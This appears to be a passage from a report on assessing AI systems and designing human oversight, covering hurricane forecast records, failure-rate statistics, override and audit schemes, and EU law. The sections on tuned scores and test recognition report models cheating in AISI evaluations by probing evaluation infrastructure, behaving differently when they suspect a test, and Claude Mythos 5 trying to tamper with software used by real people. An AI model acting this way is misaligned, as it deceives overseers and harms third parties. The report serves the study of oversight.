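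The gap grew in 2026. Through September 6, DeepMind's track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecasts' at five days, while their intensity errors were about the same, according to Local 10. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reported that DeepMind was still ahead on tracks in mid-October. These figures are preliminary and combine the Atlantic with the Pacific. The Atlantic had only ten named storms and one hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), so most of the evidence probably comes from the Pacific.

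Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), a summary of the August 2026 paper in *Nature*, reports that the model's three-day forecasts of storms from 2023 and 2024 were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. This result doesn't directly compare the model with the Center's forecasters. The live seasons are better evidence for that comparison, and they have the further advantage that nobody could have known the outcomes while building the model.

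The people who evaluate the forecasts are not entirely independent. Cangialosi and Martinez co-wrote the *Nature* paper, as did James Franklin, who compiled the 2026 figures. But measuring the distance between two points on a map leaves little room for favouritism, and outsiders can check much of the work because the Center publishes the error of each official forecast in its *Forecast Verification* database and DeepMind has released the model.

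### What the forecasters still add

Meteorologists now rely on a model they can't explain, and its record of outcomes justifies doing so. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that relying on it still makes them a little uncomfortable because "we like to know *why* you're getting the right answer".

Forecasters add steadiness. A model's predicted track can swing every six hours, and officials can't repeatedly order and cancel an evacuation. Forecasters wait to see whether a shift persists and then adjust gradually, knowing that this makes their forecasts somewhat less accurate. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its predicted track jumped around, while the official forecast moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast settled on the right track sooner.

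Average error doesn't measure steadiness, so part of DeepMind's lead may exist because the Center deliberately accepts more error to keep its forecasts steady. Nobody has published how much of the lead this explains. A program could also smooth the model's output by averaging successive runs, so steadiness alone is a weak reason to need a person.

Forecasters have a stronger case on storm intensity. Dan Brown, the Center's operations chief, explains in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that they use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure, which an algorithm's track probabilities don't show. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts also detected more cases of rapid strengthening than the models did, though most of that period came before the Center had DeepMind's model. For Hurricane Isaias, which hit Florida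 in October 2026, DeepMind's model had the best track forecast, but the Center's blended forecast was better on strength.

Some of the benefit of blending models comes from formulas. The Center's program HCCA weights models by their past performance and corrects their known biases. By September, its intensity forecasts were the best of 2026, ahead of DeepMind's and the official ones. The Center also added DeepMind's model to some of its automatic blends that year.

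People also produce the record. DeepMind trained its model partly on expert-curated observations of nearly 5,000 past storms, and the Center's staff still decide where each new storm went. Their judgement introduces some error, because the path they record, called the best track, is deliberately smoothed and can lie 5 to 10 miles from a storm's actual position at a given moment. This error hardly affects a comparison of three-day forecasts, but it is far larger than DeepMind's lead of 0.8 nautical miles at 12 hours in the Atlantic.

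### Rare failures

Ruling out rare failures takes far more cases than the 300 correct outputs in a row that put an error rate below 1%. If a system fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* trials without a failure, an overseer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. To rule out a rate of one in a million, they need about three million trials without a failure, which would take more than eight years at 1,000 a day. If one failure occurs, they need about 4.7 million trials in total.

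The trials also have to be independent. Ten thousand rewordings of the same question may tell an overseer little more than a single version would. Forecasts for the same storm have much in common too, so it is safer to count storms. Even a model that made no serious mistake on any of the ten Atlantic storms of 2026 could still make one on as many as a quarter of future storms. (The exact limit is 26%. The 3/*n* rule gives 30%, because it is only accurate when *n* is large.)

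Testers need far fewer trials if they know where failures can occur. Suppose a system can fail disastrously only in a certain kind of emergency, which arises once in 10,000 cases. If it handles 300 such emergencies without a failure, its failure rate in them is probably below 1%, and its overall rate is probably below one in a million. Reaching the same conclusion from randomly chosen cases would take about three million trials without a failure. But this method works only if the testers know every kind of emergency that matters and the system behaves in a staged emergency as it would in a real one.

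### Slow outcomes and changed conditions

Many systems will be obsolete before their results are known. If a bank replaces its model every six months and its loans last five years, it will have replaced the first model ten times by the time it has that model's full record. The bank can look at missed payments in the first year instead, but a model that predicts those well may predict losses in year four poorly. Slow feedback therefore limits organizations much as it limits individual experts.

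Even a hurricane model's track record goes out of date quickly. In October 2025, DeepMind replaced the model it had run for most of that year's season with a newer version. In 2026 it increased the number of alternative forecasts per storm from 50 to 1,000. The 2025 results are good evidence about DeepMind's methods, but they don't exactly describe the model forecasters use now. A developer can reduce this problem by running each new version on old cases, if it has stored the original inputs and hasn't trained the new version on the outcomes.

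Conditions can also change while the system stays the same. A very strong El Niño made the 2026 hurricane season unusually quiet in the Atlantic and unusually busy in the Pacific, so a forecasting system's good score that year may not carry over to a normal one. Continued scoring will eventually reveal a decline, but this can take months. If a system's error rate rises from 5% to 7%, an overseer needs about 820 cases with known outcomes for an 80% chance of detecting the change, even if they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. At 20 cases a week, that takes about nine months.

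### Systems tuned to the score

Once developers train a system to improve a score, the score may stop measuring what they care about. For example, a storm might be equally likely to hit either of two cities 400 kilometres apart. The single forecast with the smallest average squared error is the midpoint, where the storm has almost no chance of landing. A model trained on that score would learn to forecast the midpoint, and both cities might fail to prepare.

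A better score can remove this incentive. For a set of alternative forecasts, the energy score is the average distance from the forecasts to the storm's actual position, minus half the average distance between the forecasts themselves. Lower scores are better. Putting every forecast at the midpoint scores 200 in this example, and putting half on each city scores 200 − 100 = 100. The weather firm HurriLab used a version of this score that adjusts for the number of forecasts, and Lowry reports that DeepMind's models did best on Isaias by a wide margin.

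Choosing a proper score doesn't help if the system can tamper with the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has caught advanced models cheating in its evaluations. In one case, a setup error made a cybersecurity task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the evaluation's infrastructure, which set off a security alert. AISI treats its count of cheating attempts as a minimum, because the program that looks for them may miss some. An undetected cheat goes into the record as a success, so a model that gets better at cheating can appear to be getting better at the task.

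### Models that recognize tests

Unlike a weather model, a language model may behave differently because somebody is testing it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

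If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, its record understates how often it misbehaves when it suspects nothing. Let *m* be the rate at which it misbehaves when it suspects nothing, and *r* the share of tests that it suspects are tests. The misbehaviour rate in tests will then be (1 − *r*)*m*. If *r* is 96%, a true rate of 5% would appear as 0.2%.

A clean record is far less reassuring if the model can recognize tests. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model misbehaves in 5% of cases, and otherwise considers it safe. After 100 tests without misbehaviour, that chance should fall below 0.1% if the model can't recognize tests. If it suspects a test in 96% of them and therefore behaves well, the chance should fall only to about 8%. At the same rate of suspicion, ruling out a one-in-a-million failure would take 75 million tests instead of three million.

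These figures are a worst case, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it otherwise would. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, its published report on the model, gives a measure closer to *r*. During audits, investigators examined the model's internals and found evidence in 43% of the transcripts that it treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, a reader can't tell how far to discount the test results.

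Scoring real use instead of tests avoids part of the problem, but then evaluators have no evidence of a disastrous failure until it happens. A model can also mistake real use for a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation may be simulated.

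## What to leave to people, and what the law requires

An organization can decide from an AI's record whether to use it, but not what its staff should do once it is in use. Usually, a reviewer sees the AI's answer and may change it for any reason. This arrangement did badly in the larger study of bail judges and in most experiments where the AI was better than the people. Several other arrangements give people a narrower job.

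### Supplying the facts

People can observe and rate the evidence and let a formula combine it. A nurse might rate how breathless a patient is, and the system would combine that rating with the test results into a risk score. Two findings best support this approach. Doctors' ratings of biopsies predicted survival when their overall verdicts did not, and merchants raised profits by correcting a forecast and leaving the stocking decision to the algorithm.

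The arrangement fails when the people who supply the facts care about the score. A nurse who thinks a patient needs a bed can rate the breathlessness 4 instead of 3, and so override the score without any record of it. Riley found that pretrial officers adjusted facts in a similar way. A hospital can make this harder by hiding the score until the rating is final, or by having a second nurse rate some patients. A form also has no box for facts that nobody foresaw, so staff need another way to report them.

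### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers record their own view before seeing the AI's. This prevents anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and leaves a record for later analysis. The EDPS also suggests this practice for tasks that aren't urgent.

The greater benefit may be the record of people's own assessments. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure can't show whether they deferred to the system or would have reached the same conclusions alone. If officers had recorded their own assessments first, and 80% of these had matched the system's, the audit could have shown that they followed the system in three-quarters of the cases where they had disagreed with it.

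There is less evidence that answering first improves decisions. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first scored slightly lower than those who saw the AI's analysis first. People who commit to an answer may also cling to it, as many did in the experiments on advice. Answering first doesn't save labour either, because somebody still has to work through every case. It therefore makes most sense on a sample of cases, to measure the reviewers, or where a formula will combine the reviewer's answer with the AI's.

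### Restricting overrides

An organization can limit overrides to listed reasons that someone else could verify, such as an allergy to the recommended drug or a closed bridge, which makes Meehl's broken-leg exception a rule. In the earlier example, 20 of the expert's 100 disagreements with the formula were deliberate exceptions. Allowing only those 20 corrects 15 errors and adds 5, whereas allowing all 100 corrects 47 and adds 53.

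The closest thing to a test comes from the car-parts retailer, where buyers' overrides raised profitability for new products but lowered it overall. The company could easily check whether a product was new, so it could have kept the good overrides by allowing them only for new products.

A list with an "other" box soon stops restricting anything. But if overriding looks bad or takes too much effort, people stop doing it even when they should. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but according to the EDPS they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

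The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) calls for organizations to record and analyse every override. An override log omits the errors reviewers missed, so the checklist also recommends auditing a sample of all decisions, for example 10%. The reviewer in the break-even example accepted 9,465 of 10,000 outputs, including 250 wrong ones, about 25 of which would appear in a 10% sample. The EDPS warns that such audits happen after the harm, and that people outside the sample may never learn of an error in their own case. It suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

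For high-stakes decisions, the EDPS also recommends a second, independent reviewer. Whether that helps depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and two reviewers each catch half of its errors and overturn 3% of its correct outputs, with unrelated mistakes. If either can override the AI alone, they catch 75% of the errors but overturn 5.9% of the correct outputs, and accuracy falls to 93.1%. If both have to agree, they catch only 25% of the errors but overturn 0.09% of the correct outputs, and accuracy rises to 96.2%. But if both have to agree and the same correct outputs look wrong to both, accuracy falls to 93.4%, which is worse than no review. Some overlap is likely where everybody's intuition fails in the same way. Requiring agreement is also a poor rule where a missed error could be a disaster.

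An organization could also restrict who may override the AI. About one bail judge in ten beat the algorithm, so a court might let only proven judges depart from it, but such judges are hard to identify. For yes-or-no outputs, an organization needs about 150 overrides with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of recognizing a reviewer whose overrides are right 60% of the time, and even then about 5% of reviewers who are only guessing would qualify. A reviewer who overrides one output in 20 would have to handle 3,000 cases to make 150 overrides. In the bail courts, many outcomes never become known, and an update to the AI can make any reviewer's record obsolete.

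### Planting known errors

Airports measure reviewers' performance without waiting for outcomes. Bombs and guns rarely turn up in luggage, so many airports project stored X-ray images of them onto the images of real bags. According to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, many countries require this, and it also helps identify screeners who miss too many threats. The screeners learn at once whether they caught the planted item. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors in AI output in the same way. If an overseer misses them, the organization can order a break, a change of task or retraining.

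Planted errors can also be used to estimate how many real errors reviewers missed. If reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors and find 30 real ones, there were probably about 50 real errors, 20 of which they missed. This assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. If those 30 were only 30% of the real errors, there were about 100, and reviewers missed 70. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that planted images sometimes look unrealistic, which could make them less useful. An AI's most convincing mistakes are even harder to imitate, because whoever plants an error has to recognize it as an error.

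A reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error, so the organization also has to include outputs it knows to be correct and count how many the reviewer overturns. This requires a larger sample. If a reviewer catches 50 of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between 40% and 60%. If the reviewer overturns 9 of 300 correct outputs, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 5.6%, and the break-even point may well fall within that range.

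Planting errors changes the reviewers' job as well as measuring their performance. If 1 real output in 1,000 is wrong and the organization plants an error in 1 of every 100, reviewers see errors 11 times as often as before. People are especially likely to miss rare targets, so this should keep reviewers more alert, but the measured catch rate then holds only while the planting continues. Somebody also has to remove each planted error before anyone acts on it.

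### Setting goals and costs

People can also leave single cases alone and decide what the system should aim for, which limits it must respect and how bad each kind of error is. If missing a cancer is *k* times as bad as recalling a healthy patient for more tests, a hospital should recall everyone whose probability of cancer is above

1/(1 + *k*).

At that point, the two mistakes have equal expected harm. The threshold is 5% for a *k* of 19 and 1% for a *k* of 99. This works only if the system is well calibrated, but people can have a view on *k* without being able to read a scan, so patients can take part in the decision.

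The evidence for this arrangement is mostly indirect. In the Dane County trial, whether the judge did better than the score depended on how much worse one type of error was than the other, which is for the public to decide, not someone reviewing a single case. Reviewers also seem unreliable at applying values case by case. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending received recommendations, some from an AI designed to reduce bias and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

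If people choose bad goals for a system, checking case by case that it follows its rules won't reveal the mistake. In 2020, the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that adjusted students' grades based on their schools' past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students suffered most. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used.

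### Losing the skill to oversee

Most of these arrangements need people who can still do the work without AI, and routine use of AI may erode that ability. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, comparing colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced an AI detection tool with those done without AI in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more procedures in the second period.

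The 95% confidence interval for the six-point drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. But nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, and the season, an existing trend or a change in the mix of patients could account for some of the drop. For example, if doctors used the AI mostly on the patients who worried them most, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas. Adjusting for recorded differences still left the odds of finding an adenoma 31% lower, but the adjustment can't account for unrecorded differences. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline continues.

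Doctors who learn with AI from the start may be different. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with an AI tool got better results in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without one. The study included only six doctors.

How much lost skill matters depends on the job. If an AI finds more adenomas than doctors do and is always available, the doctors' unaided detection rate doesn't matter much. But when people have to take over from automation that fails, their unaided skill can be decisive. In 2009, ice disrupted the airspeed readings on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots failed to recognize that the plane had stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Investigators found that the pilots had too little training in handling such a situation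 without automation.

Mitchell and colleagues worry more generally that "oversight degrades the overseer". Much of their evidence comes from users' own reports and from studies of people who write or program with AI, so it is suggestive at best about professional reviewers. They recommend regular practice without AI, and the EDPS recommends periodic tests of how operators decide without the system. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as the Polish one, such a test would need about 825 unaided colonoscopies before and as many after, which is feasible for a department but hardly for a single doctor.

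### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems. As adopted in 2024, Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people who oversee them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output; and
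- intervene in the system's operation or stop it.

Requiring people to be aware of automation bias is a modest demand and probably an ineffective one. The physicians in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues had learned to evaluate AI output critically, but they still scored much lower when given flawed advice. The list also omits the opposite error of overturning correct outputs, which can be the larger problem when a system is accurate.

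Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, mainly because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. The article will now apply from

- 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing; and
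- 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A bank that introduces a credit model in November 2027 and never redesigns it may therefore never have to meet Article 14.

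### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorizes. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

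Because the right covers only decisions made "solely" by machine, a company can avoid it by adding a reviewer, whether or not the reviewer improves anything. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) expect in *Humanwashing* that most AI systems fall outside the rule for this reason. Their title, modelled on "greenwashing", refers to using the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe. European regulators have tried to narrow this loophole with guidance that a token gesture does not count as human involvement. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice also ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

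In July 2025, the Dutch data protection authority advised that reviewers must consider all relevant factors, not only those the algorithm used, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. This is good advice if it leads reviewers to look for missing facts, but the research on formulas suggests that they will make decisions worse if they weigh the whole case again in their heads.

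### Green's objection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green, examines 41 policies that call for human oversight. Green argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. The policies therefore "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government", because an agency can answer any doubt about a system by pointing to the person who checks it. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame that person.

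From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme issued debt notices to welfare recipients whose reported income didn't match tax data. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but the EDPS reports that many let them through without a proper check because their managers' targets rewarded volume. The risk of misplaced blame is clearest with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver was watching a television show on her phone, but investigators also found that Uber's system did too little to ensure she was supervising the car. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation.

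Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that people can perform the oversight it proposes. The public would then have to review and approve the plan.

Some systems could pass such a test. In the child-protection trials, staff made better decisions with a risk score than without one, which is the kind of evidence Green wants. But those trials took thousands of cases, and an agency would need new evidence after every major update. No feasible trial could prove that overseers will stop a disaster that occurs once in 100,000 cases. Planted errors are a more practical but partial substitute. An agency could use them before launch to show at least that its reviewers recognize the disasters it has thought of.

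The legal scholar Johann Laux, whose proposal the EDPS presents in its 2025 paper, would keep human oversight but design it on the assumption that overseers will fail, an approach he calls institutionalized distrust. Agencies would have to justify each system, limit overseers' terms, involve several people in decisions, publish tests of how well the oversight works and answer for harm in court. The requirement to justify each system is close to Green's, and the others apply once the system is running.

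The EDPS agrees with Green that oversight can't fix a bad system. Its checklist says a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into production until the developer has dealt with the risks. This rule is too strict when the alternative is worse. If staff alone are wrong in 30% of cases, and an AI is wrong in 20% before human review and 12% after it, the reviewed AI is a large improvement, even though reviewers would override about one output in eight.

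### Overseeing agents

Green wrote about algorithms that produce one score or recommendation at a time, but AI agents carry out long tasks and may ask for approval at many steps. If an agent takes 50 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, about 40% of its tasks will contain an error. An overseer who catches half of the errors reduces that to 22%. If the same overseer also wrongly stops 3% of the correct steps, nearly four in five tasks will be interrupted needlessly at least once. These interruptions usually waste time rather than reduce accuracy, but they help explain why people stop reading the requests, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue.

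They point out that an agent's overseer is often also its user, who wants the task finished and so has a reason to approve. They recommend giving the two roles to different people, letting software check whatever needs no judgement, and grouping related actions for approval. Many of their proposals, such as enforced breaks, job rotation and planted errors, don't depend on the overseer's judgement at the time, so these measures should still work when the overseer is tired. They acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well on the measurements instead of doing the job. The proposals draw on earlier research about automation, and most still need testing on agents.

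### Reasons to keep a human decision anyway

A person may have to make the decision even where an AI would be more accurate, because somebody has to answer for it. This is a good reason only if that person could have decided otherwise. A reviewer with 30 seconds per case and a target to meet can't fairly be held responsible for the decisions they sign. The official who chose the system, set its threshold and decided how many reviewers to hire had far more control over the outcome, and is usually the better person to hold responsible.

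The case for a right to contest decisions is stronger, because it can also improve accuracy. People who appeal often know something about their own case that the system doesn't. If 500 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, and 60% of the people with a wrong decision appeal, along with 5% of everyone else, there will be 775 appeals, 39% of them about real errors. The reviewer who lowered accuracy by checking everything would, by checking only these appeals, correct 150 errors and overturn about 14 correct decisions, raising accuracy from 95% to 96.4%. But nobody appeals against a loan they should not have received, and the people a wrong decision hurts most may be the least able to challenge it. People need to know that a system was involved and what its decision was based on, and they need a way to appeal that doesn't require a lawyer.

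Some decisions also have no correct answer for an AI to predict. Whether a joke is too cruel to publish or a prisoner deserves mercy depends on values, so comparing error rates can't settle it. The EDPS advises giving reviewers criteria for such cases, since what counts as toxic language differs between people and communities. A legislature or a board can still make much of the choice in advance and in public, by deciding how much one harm should count against another, and leave individual reviewers to decide the cases its rules don't cover.
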